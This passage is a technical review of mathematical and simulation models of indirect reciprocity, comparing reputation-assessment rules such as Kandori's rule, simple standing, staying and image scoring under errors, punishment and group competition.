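Defectors do very badly under both rules. Cooperators fall short by 0.059 under Kandori's rule and by 0.010 under simple standing. The shortfall under Kandori's rule is almost six times as large but still small, because only one recipient in a hundred is bad and the penalty applies only when a cooperator meets one. If μ were 0.1, ten times as many people would be bad, and the shortfalls would be 0.5 and 0.1. So when everyone shares the same opinions, the advantage of Kandori's stricter rule over simple standing grows as errors become more common.

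In an infinite population, even a shortfall of 0.010 is enough to keep unconditional cooperators out. In a finite one, chance can outweigh such a small difference, and cooperators may become common enough for defectors to exploit. Glynatsi and colleagues similarly think that a larger payoff gap between residents and mutants may explain why Kandori's rule has often won in evolutionary simulations, although its stability condition is no easier to meet than that of simple standing. To measure the gap, they compared the resident's payoff with the average over all 15 alternative action rules, with b = 1, costs of 0.2 and 0.6, and error rates of 10%. The gap was larger under Kandori's rule at both costs. However, the average gives absurd alternatives, such as refusing the good and helping the bad, the same weight as unconditional cooperation.

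### Failed help and larger errors

So far, donors have always done what they intended. Now suppose that intended help fails with probability ε, and that there are no assessment errors. A discriminator under Kandori's rule then loses her good name only if she meets a good recipient and her help fails. If she meets a bad recipient, she refuses, and refusals never fail. So

h = h(1 − ε) + (1 − h), which gives h = 1/(1 + ε).

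If one attempt in ten fails, about 91% of people are good. Simple standing gives the same result. If both errors occur, the share of good people is (1 − μ)/(1 + ε(1 − 2μ)), or about 98% when each error has a probability of 1%.

Shunning and image scoring do much worse here. Under both rules, discriminators become bad when their help fails or when they meet bad people, and they can recover only by helping someone good. As good people become rarer, so do chances to recover, and without assessment errors the share of good people falls to zero. Assessment errors help because some of them give bad people a good reputation. If both kinds of error have a probability of 1%, the share of good people settles at about a third.

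Glynatsi and colleagues also consider a third error, in which an observer mistakes a refusal for help. They reason that people who refuse have a motive to hide it. If this happens with probability d, discriminators are stable under Kandori's rule when

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(1 − d)).

The condition for simple standing is identical. Glynatsi and colleagues checked the formula numerically for a demanding game with b = 1 and c = 0.8. In that game, if only one kind of error occurs, cooperation survives assessment errors below 10%, or either of the other errors below 20%. If all three errors have a probability of 10%, cooperation requires b to be at least 1.54 times c.

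When refusals sometimes look like help, Kandori's stricter rule produces slightly fewer good reputations than simple standing, even if everyone shares the same opinions. A discriminator who properly refuses a bad recipient may seem to have helped, which makes her bad under Kandori's rule but not under simple standing. With all three error rates at 10%, the share of good reputations is 83% under Kandori's rule and 84% under simple standing.

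Some of the third-order rules tolerate errors better than either. Under staying and judging, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient remains bad, so a bad reputation tends to last longer and people have more reason to avoid one. If 10% of verdicts are wrong and there are no other errors, b must be more than 1.25 times c under Kandori's rule, but only about 1.14 times c under staying or judging. Of the leading eight, staying is stable over the widest range of errors. The success of Kandori's rule in simulations is therefore not due to an unusual tolerance of mistakes.

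Making bad labels last harms some people who did nothing wrong. Murase and Hilbe studied the opposite change, in which an interaction can alter the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. For example, a bad person might become good as soon as somebody refuses her. If this were added to Kandori's rule, her label would last only until her next turn in either role, so she would have a one-half chance of missing b, instead of missing it once on average. A good reputation would then be worth b/2, and cooperation would need b > 2c. Murase and Hilbe found the same trade-off across the rules they studied, since those that correct errors quickly need a larger benefit to be stable.

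### Costly punishment

Refusing to help is a mild punishment, and it saves the punisher money. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak tested whether a harsher punishment would work better by giving donors a third option, paying α to take β away from the recipient. With three possible actions, there are 64 second-order assessment rules and nine action rules, and they examined all 576 combinations.

Two action rules can sustain cooperation: the discriminator's, and one that helps good recipients and punishes bad ones. Punishers are stable only if observers treat every refusal to help as bad, even when the recipient is bad. Otherwise donors would save α by refusing to help bad recipients instead of punishing them. Punishers therefore aren't stable under Kandori's rule.

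Ohtsuki and colleagues summarise all the successful assessment rules in one principle. Following the action rule keeps you good, and any departure that gives you a higher immediate payoff must make you bad. A departure that lowers your immediate payoff can be judged good or bad, since nobody is tempted by it. This explains why discriminators are stable under both Kandori's rule and simple standing. Helping a bad recipient gives you a lower immediate payoff than refusing, so stability doesn't depend on how observers judge it.

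Punishment increases what a bad person loses from b to b + β. As long as punishing costs no more than helping, punishers are stable when (1 − 2μ)(b + β) > c, so they remain stable at higher error rates than discriminators. But each punishment reduces the total payoff by α + β, and the people punished are bad only because of a wrong verdict. In one of the paper's examples, b = 2, c = 1, α = ½ and β = 2. Discriminators are stable as long as fewer than 25% of verdicts are wrong, and they earn more than punishers throughout that range. Punishers are stable up to 37.5%, but above about 28.6% they earn less than a population in which nobody helps at all. Costly punishment is therefore the best option only between 25% and 28.6%, and if β rises to 2½, it is never the best option.

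Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, makes a stronger case for punishment when refusals are hard to detect. In the 2009 model, wrong verdicts weaken the incentive to help and also expose innocent people to punishment. Mistaking refusals for help also weakens the incentive, but it doesn't expose innocent people to punishment, because punishers never refuse. In the same example, with 1% of verdicts wrong and 60% of refusals passing as help, refusing bad people is no longer enough to sustain cooperation, since 0.4 × 0.98 × 2 is less than 1. Punishing them is enough, since 0.4 × 0.98 × 4 is about 1.57, and people earn 0.965 out of a possible 1. The narrow margin in the 2009 paper therefore depends partly on the kind of error it assumes.

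The leading eight stay stable when punishment is available, and they still need only b > c in the limit of rare errors. Glynatsi and colleagues add that if donors give up less by punishing than by helping, observers must condemn those who punish good recipients. Otherwise donors would punish good recipients instead of helping them and still keep a good name. The leading eight are one of six classes of stable cooperative rules in this setting. In another class, a bad donor regains her good name by giving up α to harm a good recipient, which Glynatsi and colleagues interpret as an apology. Like Dal Bó's king and serfs, this class shows that a rule can be stable without being sensible.

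### What the proofs assume

Universal refusal to help is also stable under any assessment rule, as in Kandori's 1992 theory. In a population of unconditional defectors, half the members have good reputations at any time under Kandori's rule, so a lone discriminator would keep lowering her own payoff by helping people who never help her. The stability proofs apply when discriminators are already common and don't show how they become common.

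The proofs also compare one large group with a few mutants who all act alike. A real population might contain substantial numbers of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and what each type earns would depend on the mix. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2007) studied such mixed populations in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms*.

Another assumption is that reputations are public. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) points out that this is natural if a central authority makes all the assessments. The calculation for Kandori's rule relies heavily on shared opinions, because a discriminator can be sure of approval only if she and her observers agree about the recipient.

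Finally, mutants may change how they act but not how they judge. Glynatsi and colleagues justify this by noting that the whole population shares one set of reputations, which a single person can't alter. Someone who finds Kandori's rule too harsh can still help bad people, though she loses 5.9 each time. But she can't judge by simple standing instead, because she has no other set of reputations to use. So, like Kandori's 1992 proof, these proofs can't show whether one assessment rule would displace another.

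## Mathematical models of competition between assessment rules

A model that compares assessment rules directly can't give each person a single label shared by everyone, as the stability proofs do. Suppose Ann helps Bob, who is bad, in a town where some people use Kandori's rule and others use simple standing. Ann needs two labels, because she is bad under Kandori's rule and good under simple standing. A model that gives her only one assumes in advance which group's opinion counts.

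One rule can displace the other only if its users earn more while both rules are in use. Uchida and Sigmund built a model in which this can happen.

### Two opinions of everyone

The population is large and well-mixed, and everyone helps the people they consider good and refuses to help the rest. People differ only in how they judge others. Some use Kandori's rule ("Kandori users") and some use simple standing ("standing users"). Unconditional cooperators count as people who consider everyone good, and unconditional defectors as people who consider everyone bad.

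Everyone sees everyone else's last act as a donor and judges them on that act alone. The only error is that intended help fails with probability ε. Observers make no mistakes, so they disagree only when they use different rules. Each person therefore has one reputation among standing users and another among Kandori users. Uchida and Sigmund calculate how many people have a good reputation with both groups, with neither, or with only one, assuming that reputations settle much faster than people change strategies.

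These reputations determine the payoffs. Each person is both donor and recipient at every meeting, and a Kandori user earns on average

(1 − ε)[b(x₁ + r·x₃ + s·x₄) − c·n].

Here x₁, x₃ and x₄ are the population shares of unconditional cooperators, standing users and Kandori users. Standing users consider her good with probability r and Kandori users with probability s, so the expression in round brackets is the probability that her partner tries to help her. She considers a share n of the population good, so she tries to help with probability n. The same formula applies to a standing user, with his own values of r, s and n.

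From time to time somebody copies another person's strategy, and successful people are more likely to be copied. In a large population, this leads to the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(P − P̄),

where x is the share of people using a strategy, P is what they earn and P̄ is the population average. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the others shrink.

### Who approves of whom

Uchida and Sigmund's equations give the following figures for a population with 20% unconditional cooperators, 20% unconditional defectors, 30% standing users and 30% Kandori users. The parameter values are b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, as in their diagrams.

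| Type of person | Good to standing users | Good to Kandori users | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori user | 81% | 93% | 1.32 |
| Standing user | 92% | 75% | 1.22 |
| Unconditional defector | 25% | 30% | 0.98 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 92% | 66% | 0.92 |

The population average is 1.14, so both kinds of discriminator are spreading, and Kandori users are spreading faster.

The disagreements start with the unconditional cooperators. Suppose Dora, who helps everyone, helps Bob, whom everybody considers bad. Standing users still consider Dora good, but Kandori users now consider her bad. A standing user who then helps Dora looks bad to Kandori users, and a Kandori user who refuses to help her looks bad to standing users. Each group therefore favours its own members.

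The favouritism is unequal because standing users never think badly of anyone for helping. A Kandori user can offend standing users only by refusing or failing to help someone they consider good. A standing user can offend Kandori users in the same way, but also by helping someone they consider bad. For example, the Kandori user who refused Dora now looks bad to standing users but good to Kandori users. Nobody objects if another Kandori user helps this user, but Kandori users think badly of a standing user who refuses to. This is why standing users approve of 81% of Kandori users, while Kandori users approve of only 75% of standing users.

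Kandori users also help less often, and so lose c less often, because they consider fewer people good. In the example, 13% of people are considered good only by standing users and 7% only by Kandori users, so Kandori users consider 70% of people good overall, against 75% for standing users. About half of their 0.10 lead comes from this saving, and the other half from the extra help they receive.

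Uchida and Sigmund proved more generally that Kandori users earn more than standing users, whatever the values of b and c, as long as there are some unconditional cooperators and Kandori's rule is at least as common as simple standing. Kandori's rule needs enough users because a lone Kandori user mostly meets standing users, who approve of her less often than they approve of one another. If cooperators and defectors each make up 20% of the population, as above, Kandori users start to earn more than standing users when they reach about 16% and standing users make up the other 44%. Below that share they earn less, so Kandori's rule declines relative to simple standing when it is rare.

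The same asymmetry appears in a related model from *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016), in which people get their information about others from one of two competing monitors. If one monitor uses Kandori's rule and the other a milder rule, the milder monitor's clients help the stricter monitor's clients more than they are helped in return, and Kandori's rule wins.

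### The lead disappears with the cooperators

Unconditional cooperators die out in Uchida and Sigmund's model because their payoff is always lower than that of standing users. Standing users approve of both groups equally often (92% in the table), but Kandori users approve of cooperators less often than of standing users. Cooperators also give up some of their payoff to help people whom standing users would refuse to help.

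The lead of Kandori's rule shrinks as cooperators become rarer. If cooperators make up 2% of the population in the example instead of 20%, with defectors still at 20% and the two rules equally common, the lead falls from 0.10 to about 0.015. It is zero when there are no cooperators.

At that point the two groups agree about everybody. Their rules differ only over donors who help bad people, and nobody now helps a person whom both groups consider bad. Earlier disagreements also disappear, because when a Kandori user helps someone whom only Kandori users consider good, both groups consider the donor good. Uchida and Sigmund call the result a moral consensus. Kandori users and standing users now act alike and earn the same, so the ratio between them stays what it was when the cooperators were gone.

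The remaining contest is between discriminators of either kind and defectors. Let x be the share of discriminators and h the share of people with a good reputation. When the recipient is bad, discriminators and defectors both refuse, and everyone approves. When the recipient is good, a discriminator comes out good with probability 1 − ε and a defector comes out bad. Discriminators are therefore good more often than defectors, by (1 − ε)h. Since only discriminators reward a good reputation, this difference is worth (1 − ε)b · x · (1 − ε)h per meeting. Discriminators pay (1 − ε)c · h for it, so they earn more than defectors when

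x > c/((1 − ε)b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right side is 1/2.7, or about 0.37. Cooperation spreads if discriminators make up more than about 37% of the population, and defection spreads if they make up less. For example, if 30% are Kandori users, 15% are standing users and the rest are defectors, the defectors die out and two thirds of the final population are Kandori users. If the shares are instead 20% and 10%, everyone ends up a defector.

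The threshold applies to the two kinds of discriminator combined. Once the cooperators have gone, the two rules don't really compete, because a Kandori user gains as much from additional users of the standing rule as from additional Kandori users.

Image scoring does worse. In a population of only scoring users, bad images spread until nobody helps, and Kandori users can invade. When everyone refuses everyone, a Kandori user considers about half the population good and helps them. Scoring users approve of anyone who helps, so they help her in return. She benefits if scoring users make up more than the same 37% of the population. If they make up less and the rest are defectors, too few people return her help, and the population remains uncooperative.

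When all five strategies compete, unconditional cooperators again die out, and the population settles into one of two states. One consists only of Kandori users and standing users, who help one another. In the other, at least 63% of the population are defectors and the rest are scoring users, who never help anyone there.

Uchida and Sigmund describe the advantage of Kandori's rule as slight, which seems right. It affects how many users each rule ends up with but doesn't eliminate simple standing. If mutation kept reintroducing unconditional cooperators, Kandori's rule would presumably keep gaining ground wherever it was already common, but their model has no mutation. The consensus also relies on observers who never make mistakes. Uchida and Sigmund suspected that misperceptions would do more damage than failed help, and that they might hurt both rules more than they would hurt image scoring.

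### Testing every strategy

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, extended the comparison to all 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and action rule. They too assumed a very large, well-mixed population in which people form their own opinions, observers make no mistakes, and intended help sometimes fails.

Testing every pair would have taken more than 15 million contests, so they worked in two steps. They first looked for strategies that resist every other action rule combined with the same assessment rule, much as Ohtsuki and Iwasa had. They then tested whether those strategies also resist small groups using any other strategy. With b = 2c and help failing 1% of the time, 19 strategies passed the first test, counting any two that differ only in swapping the words "good" and "bad" as one. All 19 also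 passed the second, so in this model, resisting other action rules was enough to resist other assessment rules too. The proofs for shared reputations are therefore a better guide to competition between assessment rules than their assumptions would suggest.

Of the 19, the leading eight produced the highest earnings, with almost no difference among them. Under both Kandori's rule and simple standing, people earned 99.01% of what they would have earned if everyone had always tried to help.

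A rule can resist invasion without driving the invaders out, though. If a few Kandori users join a population of standing users, and nobody helps unconditionally, the two groups agree about everyone and earn the same payoff, so the Kandori users don't spread but aren't driven out either.

The test also sets one established strategy against a few newcomers of a single kind, so it can't cover a mixture like the one in the table above. Murase and Hilbe (2024) let all the third-order rules compete in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* and found that cooperation was hard to maintain in a well-mixed population. Kandori's rule does better than simple standing when whole groups with different rules compete. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), most of the leading eight easily beat simple standing, but few beat Kandori's rule.

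Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also tested what happens if the newcomers arrive with some mistaken opinions of other people. For about 850 strategies, the mistaken opinions persisted and the newcomers who held them earned more than the residents. This did not happen with any of the 19 stable strategies. However, observers made no new mistakes after the newcomers arrived.

Cheating was a greater danger. In this version of the model, a cheat sometimes refuses to help regardless of the recipient's reputation, and others detect this with probability p. If nobody cheats yet, cheating spreads unless pb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must detect cheating more than a third of the time to stop it from spreading, the same figure as in Sigmund's rule of thumb.

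The requirement becomes harder to meet once cheating is common. If everyone cheats with probability a, and help rarely fails by accident, Kandori's rule and simple standing both need

p > c/(b(1 − a)).

At a = 0.2, this is about 42%. A population that detects 40% of cheats could therefore resist the first few but not recover from an outbreak of cheating. Strictness makes no difference because the condition is the same for both rules. Staying and judging need slightly less detection, about 38%. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention the Yámana of Patagonia, who normally shared food even with non-relatives and punished people who didn't, but reportedly cheated when their prey was easy to hide.

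### Getting started among defectors

A threshold of 37% is high for a population that starts with hardly any discriminators. Sasaki and colleagues compared rules by this threshold, which is the share of discriminators a population of defectors must contain before discriminators can take over. They considered a rule more effective if its threshold was lower, and by this measure staying is much more effective than Kandori's rule.

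Their model also uses the replicator equation and a large, well-mixed population, but reputations are public and everyone uses the same assessment rule. They analysed five such populations, one for each of the five rules, with discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors in each. Both failed help (probability ε) and wrong verdicts (probability μ) occur. Under Kandori's rule, simple standing, shunning and image scoring, the threshold is the same:

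c/((1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)b).

Without assessment errors, this is Uchida and Sigmund's threshold. Under staying, it is

μc/((1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)(b − c)).

Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the difference with b = 1.5, c = 1 and both error rates at 1%. Staying then requires about 2% of the population to be discriminators. The other four rules require about 69% by the formula, although the paper gives 66%. With b = 3, the thresholds are about 0.5% and 34%.

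To see where the gap comes from, suppose 5% of people are discriminators, 95% are defectors, and b is again 1.5. Under Kandori's rule, about 49% of the defectors look good at any time because they have refused somebody bad. A discriminator therefore helps about half of the people she meets and earns far less than a defector.

Under staying, such refusals don't improve a defector's label, so only 1% of defectors look good, all by mistake. A discriminator helps about 6% of the people she meets, and most of those she helps are other discriminators. She earns slightly more than a defector.

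Sasaki and colleagues proved that no second-order rule with fixed verdicts can bring the threshold below c/b. Discriminators and defectors both refuse bad recipients, so an observer who ignores the donor's past must judge them alike when the recipient is bad. An observer who remembers the donor's earlier label can tell them apart. Staying's advantage therefore comes from remembering the label, not from declining to judge in itself. L7, the third-order equivalent of staying, has the same advantage.

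Accurate verdicts also matter, because the threshold under staying is lower than under Kandori's rule only if μ < 1 − c/b. When b = 1.5, for example, fewer than a third of verdicts can be wrong. As verdicts become more accurate, the threshold falls towards zero. This fits another of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's results, that every strategy of always refusing could be invaded in their model, where observers make no mistakes.

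These results don't contradict Uchida and Sigmund, because the two papers address different questions. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, users of staying never meet users of Kandori's rule, so the model can't show which rule would win if they competed. Staying also has an advantage only at the start. Once everyone discriminates, about 98% of people have a good reputation under either rule, and Kandori's rule protects better against unconditional cooperators. With b = 1.5, a rare unconditional cooperator earns 0.048 less per meeting than a discriminator under Kandori's rule, compared with 0.020 less under staying.

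### Neighbours on a ring

All the calculations so far assume a well-mixed population. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017) instead simulated 400 people arranged in a ring. Each person meets and copies only their k nearest neighbours, so the population is well-mixed only when everyone is linked to everyone else. The simulations covered Kandori's rule, simple standing, shunning and image scoring, again one at a time.

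With public reputations and error rates of 1%, Kandori's rule and simple standing did best, producing almost full cooperation when b was large enough. Shunning never produced more than about 60% cooperation. Image scoring reached about 80% in networks of intermediate density, where clusters of discriminators, cooperators and defectors kept replacing one another, but it failed when everyone had many neighbours. The ring alone couldn't sustain cooperation, since almost nobody helped when there were no discriminators.

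When each observer judged separately and made separate mistakes, cooperation under Kandori's rule fell almost to zero unless each person had only two neighbours, while simple standing still sustained full cooperation. These results come from long simulations with b = 15 and c = 1. Users of the same rule disagree in these simulations because some of them have made a mistake, whereas in Uchida and Sigmund's model people disagree only because they use different rules.

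Simple standing also tends to become the most common rule when many rules compete at once. The simulations in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* start with a mixture of 16 rules, and the most common one usually changes from shunning to Kandori's rule and then to simple standing. When people make errors, the population still moves from strict rules to tolerant ones, but it passes through Kandori's rule less often and through image scoring more often.

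## Simulations in which assessment rules evolve

Uchida and Sigmund's equations give Kandori's rule a slight advantage over simple standing, but they compare only a few rules chosen in advance. A simulation can start with a random mix of rules and follow them for thousands of generations.

Brandt and Sigmund (2004), in *The Logic of Reprobation*, simulated players who each had a personal list of opinions about the others, a way of judging what they saw, and a strategy for deciding whom to help. Standing did better than image scoring by most measures, but image scoring and other ways of judging refusals could also sustain cooperation despite errors. The importance of telling justified refusals from unjustified ones depended on details of the model, such as the distribution of the number of meetings per player.

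*The Evolution of Norms* (Chalub, Santos and Pacheco, 2006) modelled conflict between groups with an extended hawk–dove game, in which each side can fight or back down. In a second paper that year, the same three researchers added other forms of conflict, let the groups use any assessment rule up to third order, and found that one rule clearly won (Pacheco et al., 2006).

### Tribes with one rule each

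The simulated world has 64 tribes of 64 people. Everyone in a tribe shares one assessment rule, but each person has one of 16 possible action rules. A third-order assessment rule covers eight cases, so it can be written as eight bits, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The table shows four rules in this form. Each group of four digits gives the verdicts on, in order, helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one.

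| Rule | If the donor was good | If the donor was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | 1001 | 1001 |
| Simple standing | 1011 | 1011 |
| Standing (L1) | 1011 | 1010 |
| Image scoring | 1010 | 1010 |

In each generation, every member of a tribe meets every other member once, for a total of about 2,000 meetings. In each meeting, one of the two is chosen at random to be the donor. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient b. One witness judges the donor by the tribe's rule, and everyone else adopts that verdict. The witness makes a mistake once in a thousand times, and donors fail to do what they intended at the same rate. Each tribe therefore has about two wrong verdicts and two failures to act as intended per generation.

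Each member then copies the action rule of someone in their own tribe, and is more likely to copy people with higher payoffs. An action rule has four bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping during copying, so two or three people per tribe start each generation with an altered rule. Uchida and Sigmund's model has no mutation, which is why unconditional cooperators disappear from it permanently.

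Selection also works between tribes, which occasionally come into conflict. In the simplest version of conflict, the tribe with the higher average payoff wins. In another, a randomly chosen tribe loses to one picked with probability proportional to its payoff. A third version is a war of attrition, in which each tribe holds out for a random time whose average grows with its payoff. A tribe with twice its opponent's payoff wins this contest two-thirds of the time. Pacheco and colleagues also tried two other versions, including the extended hawk–dove game.

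Each of the eight bits in the losing tribe's rule has some chance of changing to the winner's value, so the rule shifts only part of the way toward the winner's. Suppose a tribe using simple standing loses to one using Kandori's rule. The two rules differ in two bits, the verdicts on good and bad donors who help a bad recipient. If the loser copies only one of them, it ends up with L4 or L5, which are also among the leading eight. A tribe can therefore move from simple standing to Kandori's rule without passing through a rule that fails to support cooperation.

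Each member of the winning tribe also has a 0.5% chance of migrating to the losing tribe and replacing somebody there, which gives about one migrant for every three conflicts. Without migrants, a tribe can get stuck with uncooperative action rules, which hampers the evolution of assessment rules.

### The rule that emerged

Each run starts with random assessment and action rules. Pacheco and colleagues let it settle for 9,000 generations, then collected data from the next 1,000. They did 500 runs for each value of b.

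They then checked which value the tribes had settled on for each bit. A bit counts as settled in a run if it has the same value at least 98% of the time. Its final value is 1 if more than half of all 500 runs settled on 1, and 0 if more than half settled on 0. Otherwise, the bit remains undetermined.

The simulations produced Kandori's rule across different values of b and under every form of conflict. The form of conflict affected only how fast the tribes reached it. The result also held with a threshold of 95% instead of 98%, and with different mutation rates, tribe sizes and numbers of tribes. Santos, Chalub and Pacheco likewise report that one of the leading eight emerged whatever the type of conflict, and that it outperformed other popular rules.

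The winning rule ignores the donor's own past, although only 16 of the 256 available rules do so and the tribes could have used any of the others. The extra information evidently did not help enough to stay in use.

The test is limited because it takes a separate majority vote on each bit, so all eight bits could pass even if few runs ended with the complete rule. This is unlikely to have happened on a large scale, because the result was consistent across conditions.

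Pacheco and colleagues also compared Kandori's rule with standing, simple standing and image scoring. This time they fixed the assessment rule and let only the 16 action rules compete, still with errors and mutations. Kandori's rule did best over a wide range of b. Standing and simple standing performed very similarly, and image scoring did considerably worse than the rest.

A population of discriminators earns the same under Kandori's rule as under simple standing, so the advantage of Kandori's rule probably comes from how it treats the altered action rules that mutation produces. Flipping one bit can turn a discriminator into someone who helps bad people while her own reputation is good. Kandori's rule penalises her more heavily than simple standing does, so fewer people imitate her and the tribe is less likely to fill up with people whom defectors can exploit.

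Pacheco and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its simplicity and its robustness to errors. They compare it to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move in a repeated game, which is also simple and successful. Simplicity may well help, and later simulations examined this by scoring rules for complexity as well as cooperation. Robustness to errors is a less convincing explanation, because the stability calculations for shared reputations show that Kandori's rule and simple standing tolerate the same rates of wrong verdicts and failed help. Kandori's rule is more robust, however, against people who arrive from other tribes with different action rules, which Pacheco and colleagues also mention.

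They also see support for the rule in online trade. Research on seller ratings had found that publishing a seller's detailed feedback history promotes cooperation no more than publishing the latest rating. This fits a rule that needs only one current label per person, but simple standing and image scoring also need only one. In addition, a marketplace rating normally records how a seller treated a buyer, not whether the buyer deserved it. The finding is therefore evidence for simple reputations in general, but only weak evidence for Kandori's rule in particular. A later chapter by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2011) adds that the rule is compatible with what anthropologists expect of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, which is a similarly loose fit.

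### What the result rests on

Individuals in these simulations cannot choose their assessment rule. A rule spreads because the tribe that uses it earns more than other tribes, even if some members would do better under a different one. Pacheco and colleagues present this as group selection, following a conjecture by Ohtsuki and Iwasa that group selection might be the key to establishing cooperation. They suppose that people learn their tribe's rule through education but leave open how each person comes to hold it. The simulations therefore show which rule serves a tribe best in competition with other tribes. In a single well-mixed population, a new rule has to spread from person to person, and Uchida and Sigmund found that Kandori's rule loses ground to simple standing when it is rare.

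The bit-by-bit inheritance is also unusual. Pacheco and colleagues call it artificial but defend it as a simple way to mimic genes, which evolve independently although they work together. People who imitate a successful neighbour would more plausibly copy the whole rule, or misunderstand it in ways unrelated to its bits.

This kind of inheritance may even favour Kandori's rule for a reason unrelated to its merits. Murase and Hilbe note that "good" and "bad" are merely labels in models of this kind. One tribe could use 1 to label someone who deserves help, while another uses 0. Simple standing is then 1011 in the first tribe and 0001 in the second, repeated for both kinds of donor, while Kandori's rule is 1001 in both. If a tribe using 0001 loses to a tribe using 1011, it may copy the verdict on helping someone labelled 1 but not the one on helping someone labelled 0. It then has 1001, which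 is Kandori's rule, even though both tribes had used simple standing.

How often this happened in the simulations is unknown. It can't explain the whole result, because Kandori's rule also did better in the direct comparison, where no tribe inherited anything from another.

The tiny error rates probably matter less. Based on the stability calculations for shared reputations, Kandori's rule would probably still have won with a single witness and a larger error rate.

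The single witness is a much stronger assumption. Because the whole tribe believes the witness, a mistake never causes disagreement. If the witness wrongly calls Ann bad, a discriminator who refuses to help her keeps a good reputation. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires people to trust each other's judgments and would not be valid if individuals used different rules.

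Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, treat the single witness as a special case of an institution that judges people and broadcasts its verdicts. In their model, the institution can have several members, and the number who must approve before it calls someone good can vary. With a suitable size and approval threshold, every rule they studied could support at least as much cooperation as Kandori's rule does with one judge. The lead of Kandori's rule in the 2006 simulations therefore depends partly on how the tribes reach a verdict.

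### All the third-order strategies at once

Murase and Hilbe's 2024 simulations change several of these assumptions. Each person's strategy includes an assessment rule, and everyone forms their own opinions.

| | Pacheco and colleagues | Murase and Hilbe |
|---|---|---|
| Who has an assessment rule | the tribe | each person |
| Opinions | shared | private |
| Wrong verdicts | 0.1% | 1% in the main examples |
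| How rules spread | the losing tribe copies some bits | a person copies a whole strategy |

There are 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and action rule, or 2,080 if two that differ only by a swap of the labels "good" and "bad" count as one strategy. Murase and Hilbe also studied the 36 strategies that ignore the donor's reputation. Kandori's rule and simple standing, each combined with the discriminator's action rule, belong to both sets.

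Murase and Hilbe first considered a well-mixed population of 50. Everyone watches every meeting, judges the donor independently and makes independent mistakes. Usually the whole population uses one strategy. Occasionally someone switches to another at random, and the new strategy either dies out or takes over as people imitate those who earn more. To find the chance of a takeover, Murase and Hilbe needed both strategies' payoffs for every number of people using the new strategy, from 1 to 49. Covering all pairs of strategies took more than 500 million simulations on a supercomputer.

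Before all the strategies competed together, each one competed against only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. A successful strategy has to produce a lot of cooperation when everybody uses it and remain common in the long run. None of the 36 simpler strategies did both. Simple standing produced high cooperation but rarely became common, because it can hardly ever take over from defectors. Kandori's rule did poorly on both counts.

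L1, L2 and L7 did well on both. Under all three, defectors can't improve their reputations by refusing to help each other. This is also why staying (L7) has a low threshold in the model of Sasaki and colleagues.

When all 2,080 strategies competed, people helped less than 20% of the time. Among the 36 simpler strategies, cooperation was close to zero. L1, L2 and L7 can replace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then spread among them or their successors almost by chance, because they earn about the same. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors take over again. Kandori's rule is good at preventing this when everyone shares one opinion, but when opinions are private, a population that uses it doesn't cooperate reliably even before unconditional cooperators spread.

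The share of strategies that always defect may also hold cooperation down. Someone who never helps behaves the same whatever assessment rule she has, so 136 of the 2,080 strategies are unconditional defection, or about one in 15. In the simpler set, 10 of the 36 strategies are, more than a quarter. A random switch therefore leads to defection much more often in the smaller set. However, each set has just as many strategies that always cooperate.

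Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People play only within their own group and mostly imitate its members, but they occasionally copy an outsider who earns more. Unlike the tribes in the 2006 model, the groups don't fight, and no group imposes its rule on another. Selection acts only on individuals, although strategies from successful groups spread further because outsiders copy them.

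With the 36 simpler strategies, cooperation rose but mostly stayed below 50%, and most groups consisted of defectors. With all 2,080 strategies, almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates. A typical run began with defectors in most groups. L1 then spread, together with a variant that differs only in what a bad donor does when she meets a bad recipient. Simple standing and staying sometimes became more common later. A few groups of defectors survived throughout and kept unconditional cooperators from taking over the other groups. This required a fairly large number of groups.

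L1 is listed as standing in the table of bit strings and differs from image scoring in a single digit. Under both rules, anyone who helps is good, whoever the recipient is, so observers who disagree about Bob will still agree about Ann if she helps him. Under Kandori's rule, one observer will call her good and the other bad, so they will disagree about Ann too. L8 has the same weakness as Kandori's rule and also fails to maintain cooperation in these simulations.

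The two studies got opposite results for Kandori's rule, but they differ in too many ways for the comparison alone to identify the cause. Murase and Hilbe attribute the difference to shared opinions. They point to *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, in which members of a group share their opinions through gossip and Kandori's rule prevails again. Their own results also show that dividing people into groups isn't enough for the rule to prevail if group members judge separately.

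The ring simulations by Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues better isolate the effect of sharing judgments, because they compare shared and separate judgments within one model. Kandori's rule did well when judgments were shared and mostly failed when they were separate.

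## Simulations of cooperation and complexity under a fixed rule

After their tribal simulations, Pacheco and colleagues ran a simpler test in which everyone kept the same assessment rule and only the action rules could change. This design measures how much people help one another once they have a rule, and leaves out how the community comes to hold it. Two later studies build on this design.

The population has a fixed size, and everyone adopts a single bystander's verdict on each donor, as in the tribes. Now and then somebody compares their average payoff with another person's and may copy that person's action rule. The probability of copying is

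1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

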